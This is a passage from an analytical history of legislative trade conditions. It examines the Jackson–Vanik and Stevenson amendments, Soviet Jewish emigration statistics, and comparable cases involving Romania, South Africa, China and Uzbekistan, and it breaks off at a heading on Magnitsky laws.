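Congress had also limited Soviet borrowing, although the refusal is usually blamed on Jackson–Vanik. An amendment by Senator Adlai Stevenson III, an Illinois Democrat, capped Export-Import Bank credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. The president could not raise the cap without Congress. According to JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S* (1975), the Soviets had expected about $8 billion to develop Siberian oil and gas.

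The two laws worked badly together. Jackson–Vanik denied the Soviet Union credits unless it improved emigration or received a waiver, but even if it did everything Jackson asked, the Stevenson limit would let it borrow less than 4% of what it had hoped for. In terms of the previous section's worked example, Jackson's publicity gave B more to lose by giving way, and Stevenson's limit took away most of what B would gain.

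The best evidence on Soviet motives comes from the Soviet ambassador's account of 18 December. Dobrynin (1974), in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger*, wrote that he was having breakfast with Kissinger when an aide ran in with the TASS statement. Kissinger was furious at the lack of warning. Dobrynin answered that Congress was interfering in Soviet internal affairs, then argued mostly about credits. He said that since 1972 the Soviet Union had been able to borrow from the bank without special conditions, and that $75 million a year was "next to nothing" for two such large countries. He told Kissinger that Moscow had published the letter in response to both bills.

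Kissinger apparently did not know about the credit limit. He telephoned his deputy, shouted at him for not reporting it sooner, and then called Ford to discuss a veto. He conceded to Dobrynin that the administration had probably made a mistake by concentrating on the trade bill, which Jackson was seeking to amend, and neglecting the credit bill.

Some evidence points to the amendment instead. In his opening complaints on 24 October, Brezhnev attacked the 60,000 figure and the 18-month trial but did not mention a limit on credits. But Moscow kept Gromyko's denial private for nearly eight weeks and published it only when the credit limit was also about to pass. It would have had little reason to wait if the amendment alone had already decided the matter. When the refusal came, Kissinger called the limit "undoubtedly an important factor". He also thought the Soviets had weighed everything they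 stood to gain against the intrusion in their affairs.

The Soviet government would probably have complained but accepted the amendment if the credits had been large. Both sides' later accounts serve their own interests, though, since blaming Stevenson clears the emigration movement and blaming Congress in general clears Kissinger. According to the movement's history, Stevenson got the second law through by drawing on the support Jackson had built up, and his amendment met no opposition. This left the deal subject to two popular conditions, when it might have survived one.

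### Emigration year by year

The table gives emigration by Soviet Jews and, for comparison, by ethnic Germans, the other large group that could leave.

| Year | Jews | Germans | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | about 230 | about 350 (1960s average) | |
| 1969 | about 3,000 | about 350 (1960s average) | |
| 1970 | 1,000 | 438 | |
| 1971 | 14,300 | 446 | |
| 1972 | 31,300 | 3,313 | Diploma tax; trade agreement |
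| 1973 | 34,800 | 4,436 | Amendment introduced; tax suspended; Arab–Israeli war |
| 1974 | 20,200 | 6,345 | Kissinger–Jackson letters |
| 1975 | 13,200 | 5,752 | Law in force; Moscow refuses its terms |
| 1976 | about 14,300 | 9,704 | |
| 1977 | about 16,700 | 9,274 | |
| 1978 | about 28,900 | 8,455 | |
| 1979 | 51,320 | 7,226 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan (December) |
| 1980 | 21,471 | 6,954 | US boycott of the Moscow Olympics |
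| 1981 | 9,447 | 3,773 | |
| 1982 | 2,688 | 2,071 | |
| 1983 | 1,314 | 1,447 | |
| 1984 | 896 | 913 | |
| 1985 | 1,140 | 460 | Mikhail Gorbachev takes office |
| 1986 | 914 | 753 | |
| 1987 | about 8,200 | 14,488 | |
| 1988 | about 19,400 | 30,136 (to September) | |
| 1989 | about 72,500 | – | |
| 1990 | 213,042 | – | First US waiver for the Soviet Union (December) |
| 1991 | about 186,000 | – | Soviet Union dissolves |

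The figures for 1970–1975 come from *USSR*, a folder of White House papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. The Jewish figures for 1979–1986 and the German figures from 1976 come from Salitan (1989), in *The Dynamics of Emigration and Nationality in the Soviet Union*. The remaining numbers are commonly published totals.

Counts differ because officials counted different things, but the differences do not change the overall trend. Some officials counted visas and left out children, while others counted arrivals in Vienna or in Israel, often months later. In 1975, about 13,200 people received visas for Israel and about 8,500 settled there. For 1990, one count gives about 201,300 emigrants instead of 213,042.

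Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union first peaked in 1973, when the amendment had been proposed but was not yet law. About 66,000 Jews left in 1972 and 1973, compared with about 44,000 in the three years from 1975 to 1977. These figures conflict with The Forward's account, which dates the mass emigration to after the amendment's passage.

Emigration also began falling before the amendment became law. Monthly figures in the White House papers peak at 4,300 in October 1973, drop to 2,400 in January 1974 and reach 1,500 by May. They averaged about 1,580 in the second half of 1974, compared with 2,900 in 1973 and 1,100 in 1975. So nearly three-quarters of the fall between 1973 and 1975 had happened before Ford signed the law. Moscow's refusal in January 1975 may explain the rest.

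### What drove the numbers

Robert Freedman, a political scientist who edited a 1984 book on Soviet Jewry, is most associated with the view that emigration rose and fell with US–Soviet relations. On this account, Moscow let more people leave when it wanted something from Washington and fewer when it had given up on getting it. Emigration broadly fits this pattern, having risen during détente, collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan and recovered under Gorbachev. JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* described the same pattern but noted that observers disagreed about what the amendment had contributed.

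Salitan thought this was largely wrong for the years after 1975. Jewish emigration accelerated in the late 1970s while US–Soviet relations worsened, and German emigration fell after 1976 while Soviet relations with West Germany improved. She looked for causes inside the Soviet Union and argued that in the 1970s the authorities used Jewish emigration to ease ethnic tension. Jews held many skilled jobs in the non-Russian republics, and local people could take those jobs when they left. By the 1980s the government was worried about labour shortages and sharply restricted emigration.

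Her objection to the barometer theory is stronger than her own explanation, a labour shortage. Jewish emigration peaked at 51,320 people in 1979, about one Soviet citizen in 5,000, so a labour shortage can hardly explain why the government cut the number by 95% in three years. The labour argument works better for the Germans, who were mostly labourers and whom the government may also have wanted to keep in Kazakhstan as a "European" presence.

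The timing of the 1979 decision is also a problem for the simple form of the barometer theory. JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* summarises research by the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, which concluded that the Soviet leadership decided to cut emigration in the summer of 1979. That was months before the invasion of Afghanistan and the American response. A defender of the theory can reply that Moscow had already lost hope of better relations, or that the earlier rise was an attempt to repair bad ones. But if emigration can rise both when relations are good and when Moscow wants to improve bad ones, it is hard to say what pattern would count against the theory.

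The German column allows a rough test. Between 1971 and 1987, the two totals moved in the same direction in 11 of 17 years, only slightly more often than expected by chance. Both fell from 1980 to 1984, which is consistent with a general tightening but doesn't separate foreign causes from domestic ones, so the years in which they diverged are more useful.

In 1974 Jewish emigration fell by 42%, while German emigration rose by 43%. Détente was still alive and the authorities were plainly not closing the border to everyone, so the fall had a cause specific to Jews. The Soviet government may have been punishing them for the amendment or avoiding offence to its Arab allies after the October 1973 war, or fewer people may have wanted to move to Israel after the war. Brezhnev's figure of 14,000 would-be emigrants supports this last explanation, but Jackson's list of 120,000 contradicts it. The White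 House papers cite estimates of up to 200,000 valid invitations from Israel, though not everyone who held one meant to use it. Demand was probably well above the number of visas, so Brezhnev's figure looks too low.

In 1987 emigration of Soviet Germans rose about nineteen-fold and that of Soviet Jews about nine-fold. American legislators had campaigned mainly for the Jews, so the larger German increase looks more like general liberalisation under Gorbachev than a concession to Congress. American diplomats were also pressing Moscow, in parallel with Congress. The Wende Museum's *The Emigration Process from 1987 to 1989* reports that in April 1987 the two countries' foreign ministries set up joint groups to discuss specific humanitarian cases.

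Both theories may be right about different years. The minutes make clear that Brezhnev was thinking about Washington in March 1973, though Salitan could not have read them in 1989. Her domestic explanation mostly concerned later years.

### Whether the law helped

Jackson and the Soviet Jewry movement argued that Moscow would treat emigrants decently only if it faced a penalty for treating them badly. The diploma tax is their best evidence. The Soviet authorities introduced it about two months after Nixon's friendly visit to Moscow in 1972, when nobody was threatening their trade, and stopped collecting it once the threat was serious. Without the amendment, Kissinger would also have been unlikely to hold the talks that produced the assurances in his October letter.

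The people most exposed to retaliation also supported the amendment. In March 1973, 309 refuseniks from six cities signed a letter backing it, and 83 Jews signed another in September 1974. Around seventy activists signed a third after emigration conditions had worsened. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, also urged Congress to adopt the amendment. Their support deserves some weight because they knew the Soviet authorities better than any American senator did. But the signers were activists, and they can't speak for the families who might have left quietly in 1975 but found they couldn't.

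The defenders' larger claim, that the amendment led to mass Jewish emigration, is harder to accept. *Time to Repeal Jackson-Vanik in Central Asia*, published in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, calls the amendment a "historic success" and cites the roughly one million Soviet Jews who moved to Israel. Most of them left after 1988, when the law had already been in force for more than a decade, including five years in which fewer than 3,000 Jews a year got out. The offer of better trade terms may have given Gorbachev a reason to allow emigration, but he had many other reasons to reform.

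Nixon and Kissinger warned from the start that the amendment would damage détente and hurt the people it was meant to help. They could cite the rise in emigration from 1,000 in 1970 to nearly 35,000 in 1973 without any such law. When the Soviet Union rejected the trade agreement in January 1975, Kissinger said the United States had favoured wider emigration in private "and, for a time, not ineffectively". Emigration that year was 62% below its 1973 peak.

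The critics' case also has weak points. Jewish emigration did rise in 1971 and 1972, before the amendment, but private diplomacy worked in 1973 partly because Congress was threatening something worse. The collapse in emigration from late 1973 came too early for the statute to have caused it, although the House vote and the pending bill might have contributed. The critics also struggle to explain why a record number of Jews left in 1979, when the law fully applied to the Soviet Union and no waiver was in place.

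The case is clear evidence of what legislators will insist on. More than three-quarters of the Senate backed a condition that the president opposed, and hardly anyone left the coalition after Moscow gave up the tax. Congress completed the bill even after the Soviet government had publicly rejected its terms.

The threat of the condition helped more than the enacted law. The threat probably ended the diploma tax and won exit for some people whom the authorities had refused permission to leave. The law brought no visible Soviet concession for years and, together with the credit limit, caused the trade agreement to collapse. This weakens the hand-tying argument. The critics' prediction about pending bills fits 1973 but not 1974, when the pressure peaked and Jewish emigration fell by two-fifths.

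Jackson might have done better to accept the suspension of the tax in the spring of 1973 and keep the bill in reserve, but Moscow would have known that he could not keep 76 senators waiting indefinitely.

### The law after the Soviet Union

George H. W. Bush first waived the condition for the Soviet Union in December 1990, after large-scale emigration had begun. The Soviet Union dissolved a year later, and the condition then applied to its successor states. Congress has since exempted most of them, including Armenia, Georgia and Ukraine. It ended the condition for Russia in 2012, in the same act that created the first Magnitsky sanctions.

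The amendment still covers Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, along with Belarus, Cuba and North Korea. Steve Daines, a Republican senator from Montana, complained at a hearing that the first five were listed with the other three, according to UZA (2026), Uzbekistan's state news agency. Kazakhstan gets the usual low tariffs through certification, and Turkmenistan through a waiver that presidents renew each year.

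For a country in Kazakhstan's position, the amendment's remaining harm is mostly uncertainty, along with a legal problem at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Congressional Research Service notes that WTO members owe each other most-favoured-nation tariffs "immediately and unconditionally", and a status that depends on a yearly or twice-yearly report is not unconditional. Tajikistan joined the WTO in 2013 and Kazakhstan in 2015.

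Members of Congress have tried several times to grant Central Asian countries permanent normal trade relations. A House bill for Kazakhstan went to committee in October 2021 and got no further, according to LegiScan's *US HB5544* (2021). A Senate attempt followed in 2023. In November 2025 Daines and three colleagues from both parties introduced S.3103, which would grant the status to the Central Asian countries, and the House has an identical bill, H.R.5917. Daines said in July 2026 that he hoped Congress would pass the measure by the end of the year, for Azerbaijan as well as the four Central Asian states, and that he expected the administration's support.

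Minerals have helped the case for ending the amendment's trade restrictions more than emigration has. On 2 September 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee held a hearing on supplies of critical resources. Its chairman, Jason Smith, pointed out that Kazakhstan provides more than a quarter of American uranium imports. Three of the five witnesses wanted to end the restrictions on Kazakhstan and other qualifying states, and a fourth urged Congress to consider it (The Times of Central Asia, *Kazakhstan Takes Center Stage in U.S. House Critical Minerals Hearing*, 2026). At a think-tank event the same day, Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat on the committee, called the amendment a "Cold War relic" (Kemelova, *US Lawmaker Urges End to Cold War-Era Trade Restrictions on Kazakhstan*, 2026).

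Panetta also praised Kazakhstan's political reforms and said that more could be done. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's article objects to this reasoning because it turns an emigration law into a general tool for human-rights pressure. Kazakhstan's government met the law's written standard in the 1990s, but Congress is now also interested in its presidential term limits and its uranium. As of October 2026, the US-funded outlet Азаттык Азия was still asking why Congress had discussed repeal for so many years without passing it, in *Почему отмену поправки Джексона — Вэника для Центральной Азии обсуждают много лет*.

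## Trade conditions after 1975: Romania, South Africa, China and Uzbekistan

Romania accepted the Jackson–Vanik amendment's terms about three months after Moscow refused them. On 24 April 1975, Gerald Ford waived the emigration condition for Romania, the first such waiver, according to *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj 2005). Presidents renewed it every summer through 1987. The Soviet government never received low tariffs under the amendment, so Romania better shows how a yearly deadline affects a government that has them and wants to keep them.

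Legislatures later tried other forms of conditions. Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986 and listed the steps that would end them. It fought two presidents over tariffs on Chinese goods, and the European Parliament withheld its consent to a textile agreement with Uzbekistan. These cases can be compared on what the legislature demanded, what the other government stood to lose, who could waive the condition, how the government responded and how the condition ended.

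### Romania

The law required Romania to satisfy the president only on emigration, but Congress used the yearly review to ask for more. Senator John Heinz said in August 1986 that the reviews went well beyond the number of emigrants, to freedom of speech, freedom of religion and minority rights (Senate Finance Committee, *MFN Status for Romania*, 1987). Romania had a lot to lose, since it sold $928 million of goods to the United States in 1985 and bought only $203 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Romania Breaks Its Bargain with the U.S. on Trade Favors*, which argued for ending Romania's most-favored-nation status.

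Congress could overturn the president's waiver, and until a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 one house could do so alone. By Pregelj's count, members introduced 11 resolutions against Romania's waiver between 1975 and 1984, and neither house passed any. Administrations also had a reason to renew the waiver that had little to do with emigration. Edward Derwinski, a senior State Department official, told senators in July 1985 that Romania kept some independence from Moscow on foreign and defence policy (Senate Finance Committee, *MFN Status for Hungary, Romania, China, and Afghanistan*, 1986).

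Romania might have let many of its emigrants go even without pressure from Congress. *Most Favoured Nation?* (Booth, 1987) reported that more than 154,000 Romanians left between 1975 and the summer of 1986. Over 80% of them went to West Germany or Israel, and both governments paid Romania in hard currency for each emigrant. Most were ethnic Germans or Jews, so their departure also made the population more uniformly Romanian, which the regime seems to have wanted.

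Emigration to the United States is better evidence, because the US government had no such payment scheme. It rose from 407 in 1974 to 1,339 in a twelve-month period soon after, according to JTA's *Emigration from Rumania to Israel Rose Slightly Between June 1974-75*. Derwinski said the 1984 figure was ten times the 1974 figure.

The clearest success closely resembled the end of the Soviet diploma tax. In November 1982 Romania began making emigrants repay the cost of their education beyond the compulsory level in foreign currency, which Romanians normally could not own. On 4 March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced that he would end Romania's tariff status on 30 June if the decree was still in force (White House, 1983). Dam (1983) reported in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dam to President Reagan* that, as a result, Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, would stop applying the decree to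 people leaving for the United States from 1 May, and that his government hoped to stop for everyone by June. It did not intend to say so publicly.

This episode fits both accounts from bargaining theory. The threat was public and had a fixed date, in line with the hand-tying argument, but the government still wanted to give way in private. It probably helped that Reagan made only one demand and that everyone knew he preferred to keep the status in place.

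Romania made other concessions around the time of the reviews. Only about 320 Jews left for Israel in the first half of 1979, roughly half the previous year's rate. In July American Jewish leaders obtained assurances from Romanian officials and recommended renewal on that basis. JTA's *Situation of Rumanian Jews* reported that departures rose to about 150 a month in the last quarter, so in this case Romania continued to cooperate after the summer review.

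In June 1985 Derwinski spent more than three hours with Ceaușescu and gave the Romanian government a list of 23 emigration and marriage cases, 11 of which it had approved by the Senate hearing five weeks later. Romanians who received emigration passports had been losing their jobs and social services while they waited, sometimes for years, for American visas. Derwinski also negotiated an agreement that Romania would issue these passports only to people whom the United States was ready to process. Booth, who was sceptical about much else, considered this a real achievement.

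The prisoner releases are harder to judge. In the week of the 1985 hearing, Derwinski told senators that a court had reportedly convicted Constantin Sfatcu, a religious activist. Sfatcu received five years, officially for assaulting a policeman. Romania released him and another prominent religious prisoner in the three months before the 1986 renewal. At about the same time, it resolved the cases of a founder of a free trade union and a young engineer jailed for leaflets against Ceaușescu.

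Opponents of renewal said that Romania arrested people at will each autumn and released a few famous prisoners each spring. Booth found no evidence that it arrested people to trade them later, but agreed that most of the gains were superficial and short-lived. Heinz's testimony gives some support to both sides. By August 1986, 126 of the 271 family and emigration cases on a June 1985 congressional list had ended in departure, and Romania had approved another 71. But the week before he testified, the authorities had demolished Bucharest's Spanish synagogue despite Jewish protests.

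By then Congress was losing patience with Romania. Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 671* (1986) records that in July 1986 the House voted 216 to 190 to set aside a motion to bring a resolution against the waiver to the floor. The next year the House voted 232 to 183 to suspend Romania's most-favoured-nation status for six months, according to *The American Senate Passed the Bill to Suspend Rumania's Duty Concession* (1987). The Senate followed in June by 57 to 36. Senator William Armstrong called Romania one of the world's most repressive regimes. John Danforth replied that suspension would end American leverage and hurt families who hoped to leave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Strips Romania of Trade Benefit*. The main Jewish organisations sided with Danforth. The president of B'nai B'rith warned that the vote could jeopardise emigration, according to JTA's *B'nai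 B'rith Protests as Rumania Loses MFN Status*.

The suspension was part of a large trade bill that the two houses had not yet reconciled when Romania renounced its most-favored-nation status in February 1988. Romania had sold $775 million of goods to the United States the year before, and Romanian sources thought the decision could cost up to $250 million in trade. *Romania Renounces Most-Favored-Nation Status* (1988) describes a visit three weeks earlier by the deputy secretary of state, John Whitehead, who raised human rights. By Whitehead's account, Ceaușescu essentially told him to stop meddling. Romania promised to keep allowing emigration to reunite families, whatever happened to trade.

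Romania's renunciation of most-favored-nation trade status shows a limit of yearly pressure. Ceaușescu accepted the annual reviews while they concerned exit permits and a few prisoners. He gave up the status when Congress was also demanding better treatment of the Hungarian minority and of churches, which would have required him to change how he governed. George H. W. Bush restored the waiver in August 1991, after a revolution had overthrown Ceaușescu, and Congress granted permanent status in 1996.

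### South Africa

South Africa already traded with the United States on ordinary terms when Congress passed the *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986*, which banned most new loans and investment and stopped imports of South African coal, uranium, steel, textiles and farm goods. Reagan vetoed the bill (White House, *Veto of H.R. 4868*, 1986), arguing that broad sanctions would hurt black workers most. Many Republicans joined the vote to override him, which passed the House by a margin usually given as 313 to 83 and the Senate by 78 to 21.

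The act's stated goal was broad. In U.S. Congress' *Sanctions Against South Africa* (1986), which reprints the policy sections, American policy was to encourage reforms leading to a "nonracial democracy". The exit clause, section 311, was more specific. Most of the sanctions would end if the government took five steps:

1. free Nelson Mandela and everyone else it held for their political beliefs or had detained unduly without trial
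2. lift the state of emergency and free those detained under it
3. legalise democratic political parties and let people of all races take part in politics
4. repeal the Group Areas Act and the Population Registration Act, which segregated housing and classified everyone by race
5. agree to negotiate in good faith with representatives of the black majority, without preconditions

The president could ease the sanctions early only if the government had taken the first step and three of the others and was making substantial progress towards ending apartheid. He could not waive them on national-interest grounds alone, and Congress could overrule him by joint resolution even when the conditions were met. The list did not require an election, so South Africa could satisfy it while black citizens still had no vote in national elections.

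For about three years the government did little that the list required. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, and in February 1990 he freed Mandela and legalised the African National Congress. Parliament repealed the two racial laws in June 1991. In *Executive Order 12769*, issued on 10 July, Bush (1991) concluded that South Africa had taken every step on the list and that the sanctions had therefore ended. His critics objected that some political prisoners were still in jail. The list was the most precise in any of the four cases, but it still left room to argue about who counted as a political prisoner.

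How much the law contributed is still disputed. Congress repealed its remaining provisions in November 1993 through the *South African Democratic Transition Support Act of 1993* (1993), which found that American sanctions had "helped bring about reforms". This is weak evidence, because Congress was judging its own work. The General Accounting Office, which audits the executive for Congress, had reported that the Reagan administration only partly enforced the earlier law, though Bush promised full enforcement in 1989.

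South Africa was also under other pressure. Foreign banks had refused to renew its loans in 1985, a year before the act. Strikes and uprisings had made the country hard to govern, and the decline of Soviet power made it easier for white leaders to accept legalizing the African National Congress. De Klerk carried out the American list item by item, but Mandela's party and many other governments were demanding nearly the same things. American sanctions probably helped as part of this wider isolation, but it is difficult to argue from these dates that they were decisive.

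### China: votes to add conditions

Since 1980, China had held its tariff status under the same kind of waiver as Romania. According to *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status* (Dumbaugh, 1998), members of Congress introduced no resolutions against renewal in 1989, although the Chinese army had killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing that June. They turned to tariffs in 1990, after Bush had vetoed or waived several of their other measures and they had learned that he had secretly sent two senior officials to Beijing a month after the killings.

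Losing the status would have raised the average American tariff on Chinese goods from about 7.5% to about 45%. Congress could end the status by joint resolution or pass a bill adding conditions to the next year's renewal. Bush opposed both. The table lists votes in favour first.

| Year | House vote to end the status | Votes on adding conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 247–174 | House 384–30; no Senate vote |
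| 1991 | 223–204 | House 313–112; Senate 55–44; House on the compromise text 409–21 |
| 1992, first bill | – | Senate 59–39; Bush vetoes; House overrides 357–61; Senate fails to override, 60–38 |
| 1992, second bill | 258–135 | House 339–62; Senate by voice vote; Bush vetoes; House overrides 345–74; Senate fails to override, 59–40 |
| 1993 | 105–318 | None |
| 1994 | 75–356 | House rejects tariffs aimed at army and state firms, 158–270 |
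| 1995 | Set aside, 321–107 | None |
| 1996 | 141–286 | None |
| 1997 | 173–259 | None |
| 1998 | 166–264 | None |

The Senate never passed a resolution to end China's most-favored-nation status. It also failed to override President Bush's vetoes of two bills that set conditions on renewing the status, falling six votes short of the required two-thirds in March 1992 and seven short in October.

The conditions changed as sponsors looked for votes. The conditions in the 1990 House bill were that China release political prisoners, improve political freedoms and end religious persecution. Nancy Pelosi's 1991 bill, as the House passed it, added conditions on missile sales, coercive abortions and Taiwan's membership of the world trade body. The second bill of 1992 required the president to certify that China had met a list of human-rights conditions or made significant progress on them. If China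 had done neither, only goods from state-owned companies would lose low tariffs.

That last provision addressed one of the administration's better arguments, that high tariffs would ruin private exporters in southern and coastal China, who were among the country's most Western-oriented people. Opponents replied that customs officers could not tell which goods came from state firms, and that the United States needed China's cooperation at the UN Security Council. Secretary of State James Baker called conditional renewal "tantamount to withdrawal", because it made American interests depend on what Beijing did next. Supporters said that they wanted to use the tariffs as pressure, not to cut off trade, and that nothing else gave the United States as much leverage. They pointed out that China was still arresting and torturing people after three years of Bush's engagement. Some opponents suspected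 that the supporters cared mostly about Chinese imports.

The pending bills mainly affected Bush. To keep enough senators on his side in 1991, he wrote to Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, promising to act on their concerns. His administration investigated Chinese trade practices and prison-made exports, and began to support Taiwan's entry into the trade body. By mid-1992 China had signed an agreement on intellectual property, lifted some trade barriers and promised not to send two types of missile to the Middle East. But it had not made even the small gestures on Tiananmen prisoners that would have helped Bush in Congress.

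### China: Clinton's order and the end of the link

As a presidential candidate, Bill Clinton had backed the second 1992 bill. On 28 May 1993 he put a version of it into effect through *Executive Order 12850*, which cited the concerns of Congress and the public. China would keep its low tariffs for a year. The secretary of state could then recommend another year only if it would substantially promote free emigration and China was complying with a 1992 agreement to stop exporting goods made by prisoners.

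The secretary also had to find "overall, significant progress" in five areas:

- respect for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights
- the release of political prisoners, and an acceptable account of them
- humane treatment of prisoners
- protection of Tibet's religious and cultural heritage
- foreign radio and television broadcasts into China

Clinton moved weapons sales and trade disputes to separate tracks. Pelosi and George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, set aside their own bills. Dumbaugh writes that most observers expected Clinton to have little trouble certifying progress the following year.

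China released Wei Jingsheng, its best-known political prisoner, six months before the end of a 15-year sentence, and later rearrested him. It expelled Han Dongfang, a labour activist from the 1989 protests. In August the administration determined that China had sent missile technology to Pakistan, and in October China tested a nuclear weapon. In its human-rights report of February 1994, the State Department found only "limited progress". Tim Wirth, who presented the report to Congress, said this was not enough for renewal. Secretary of State Warren Christopher went to Beijing in March to ask for faster change.

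On 26 May 1994 Clinton said that China had resolved the emigration cases and agreed on how to handle disputes over prison labour, but had not made significant progress overall (Clinton, 1994, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He renewed China's trade status anyway and said that future renewals would not depend on human rights. He kept the other Tiananmen sanctions, banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition, and promised more broadcasting.

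The threat was probably never very believable. Herwig writes in *The Crisis of Linkage*, an archival study, that the order "seemed to condition" trade on human rights. Officials were already reassessing the policy in September 1993, less than four months after Clinton signed the order, and then visited Beijing one after another. Clinton had also made the commitment through an order that he could undo alone. By 1994, trade with China was worth much more to the United States than the tariff cut in the earlier worked example was worth to state A. Exporters and farmers wanted that trade, as did the members of Congress who represented them.

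Supporters of linkage can fairly say that nobody tested a serious threat. Their opponents' theory has not done well either. Clinton (1993), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, hoped that a growing middle class with fax machines and access to CNN would help open China. Decades of trade have not prevented the repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong that Congress has since legislated against.

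The House votes help show how firmly legislators insist on conditions. In July 1992, 339 members voted for conditions. In August 1994 the House voted 280 to 152 to endorse renewal without them, although China had just failed the test. Many members were new, and Democrats now had a president of their own party to support. Members had also been able to support conditions in the earlier votes without much risk of having to raise tariffs. Dumbaugh says that Bush's promised veto made the 1990 vote look "more symbolic than substantive".

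In 2000 Congress voted to end the yearly review and grant China permanent normal trade relations. The votes are usually given as 237 to 197 in the House and 83 to 15 in the Senate, and the status took effect in January 2002. Supporters argued that American companies would otherwise miss out on the market access China was offering in order to join the World Trade Organization. Opponents said that Congress was giving up its main source of leverage, though Congress had not come close to using it since 1992.

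The same law created the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, whose members come from both houses of Congress and the administration. It publishes a yearly report and keeps a database of political prisoners. The commission can embarrass Beijing and inform Congress, but China doesn't lose any trade if its findings are bad.

### Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan

The European Parliament had a simpler way to apply pressure, because a 2011 protocol extending the EU's partnership agreement with Uzbekistan to textiles needed its consent to take effect. Every autumn the Uzbek state sent large numbers of people, including schoolchildren, to pick cotton. RFE/RL reported that the foreign affairs committee voted unanimously against the protocol. In December the full Parliament postponed its decision.

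The Parliament said it would consider giving consent only if Uzbekistan admitted observers from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, according to Parltrack, a database of the Parliament's work. It also wanted the ILO to confirm that child and forced labour were being eliminated. No president or commissioner could waive these terms, but the Parliament itself could drop them.

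The ILO monitored the harvests of 2013, 2014 and 2015. According to the European Parliament's *EC/Uzbekistan Partnership and Cooperation Agreement*, the ILO's last mission found that child labour had virtually disappeared but could not conclude that forced labour had. The Parliament still consented to the textiles trade deal on 14 December 2016, by 564 votes to 100 with 41 abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *EU parliament approves textiles trade deal with Uzbekistan ending five year stalemate*.

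The majority in the European Parliament wanted to reward progress and encourage more of it, according to the Parliament's *Extension of the provisions of the EC/Uzbekistan Partnership and Cooperation Agreement*. In *European Parliament agrees Uzbek trade deal*, written for the campaign group Anti-Slavery International, Eldridge (2016) feared that the vote would effectively condone mass forced labour. Independent monitors were still reporting that the state made students and public employees pick cotton and interrogated people who spoke out. The Parliament warned that it might ask for a suspension if this continued. But this threat was weaker than the power to block the deal, which the Parliament had just given up, because the European Commission and the member governments would have to agree to a suspension.

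In this case the optimists were broadly right. Shavkat Mirziyoyev, who became president in 2016, gradually ended the practice, and in 2022 the ILO reported that the 2021 harvest had been free of systematic forced labour. The Parliament deserves only part of the credit, because foreign clothing brands were also boycotting Uzbek cotton, the World Bank had tied some of its lending to labour monitoring, and Mirziyoyev wanted foreign investment. The Parliament's 2011 refusal probably did more to get the observers admitted than to influence what happened after the consent vote.

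Turkmenistan also forced people to pick cotton, but the Parliament asked it for much more than an end to forced labour. The EU signed a partnership agreement with Turkmenistan in 1998, and two decades later the Parliament was still withholding consent. In 2019 it set out benchmarks that also covered the political system, secret detention, torture, freedom of movement and independent civic groups. Turkmenistan had little reason to meet them, because an interim agreement had already given it the trade provisions in 2010 and its main export, gas, did not depend on European tariffs. By withholding consent, the Parliament avoided endorsing one of the world's most closed dictatorships, but it brought little visible change there.

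### Narrow and broad demands

| Case | Main demand | At stake | Who could set it aside | Response | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | Freer emigration; later, religious and minority rights too | Low tariffs and credits | The president, each year | Dropped an exit tax, eased procedures, freed some prisoners | Romania renounced the status, 1988 |
| South Africa | Five listed steps | Investment, loans and many exports | The president, after most of the steps | Took the steps in 1990–1991, with some prisoners in dispute | President found the list complete, 1991 |
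| China | Emigration, prison labour and progress in five broad areas | Low tariffs | The president who imposed it | Moved on the first two, fell short on the rest | Clinton dropped it, 1994 |
| Uzbekistan | ILO access and an end to child and forced labour | Easier textile exports | The European Parliament | Admitted the ILO, nearly ended child labour | Parliament consented, 2016 |

Comparing different demands on the same government is more informative than comparing countries, because the leaders and the benefit are the same. Narrow demands did better on this comparison. China made concessions on emigration and prison labour but not on Tibet or dissent. Romania dropped a tax and changed a passport rule but went on demolishing churches. Uzbekistan took children out of the fields well before it stopped conscripting adults.

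This does not show that precise wording was the reason, because the narrow demands were mostly also easier for rulers to accept. Few rulers depend on an exit tax or on child cotton-pickers to stay in power, whereas free speech could bring down a government like Ceaușescu's. South Africa is the one case where the demands were easy to check but very hard for the government to accept. It met them, but only under a new leader and under pressure from many sources.

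Precise conditions helped to settle when they had been met. Bush could compare South Africa's record with five listed steps, even if people disputed whether it had met the one on political prisoners. Clinton's vague standard should have let him call almost anything China did progress, but his own State Department had publicly said that China had done too little. He had to either break off normal trade with China or openly back down.

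Narrow demands also have a drawback, because a government can comply with them and abuse other people instead. Uzbekistan could replace schoolchildren in the cotton harvest with teachers and nurses. Romania could release a prisoner who was famous that year and arrest someone less well known.

Four cases can show only a little about the effects of trade conditions. They are well known because they produced long public fights, so they leave out governments that gave way quietly before anyone voted and conditions that legislators never proposed because they looked hopeless. The largest changes, in South Africa and Uzbekistan, followed changes of leader that may have had little to do with the sanctions or the withheld vote. There is also no way to know what Romania would have done without yearly reviews.

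All four cases concerned trade, where the side imposing the condition could usually tolerate a delay. The exception was China in 1994, when the United States gave way first.

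## Magnitsky laws: sanctions on named officials

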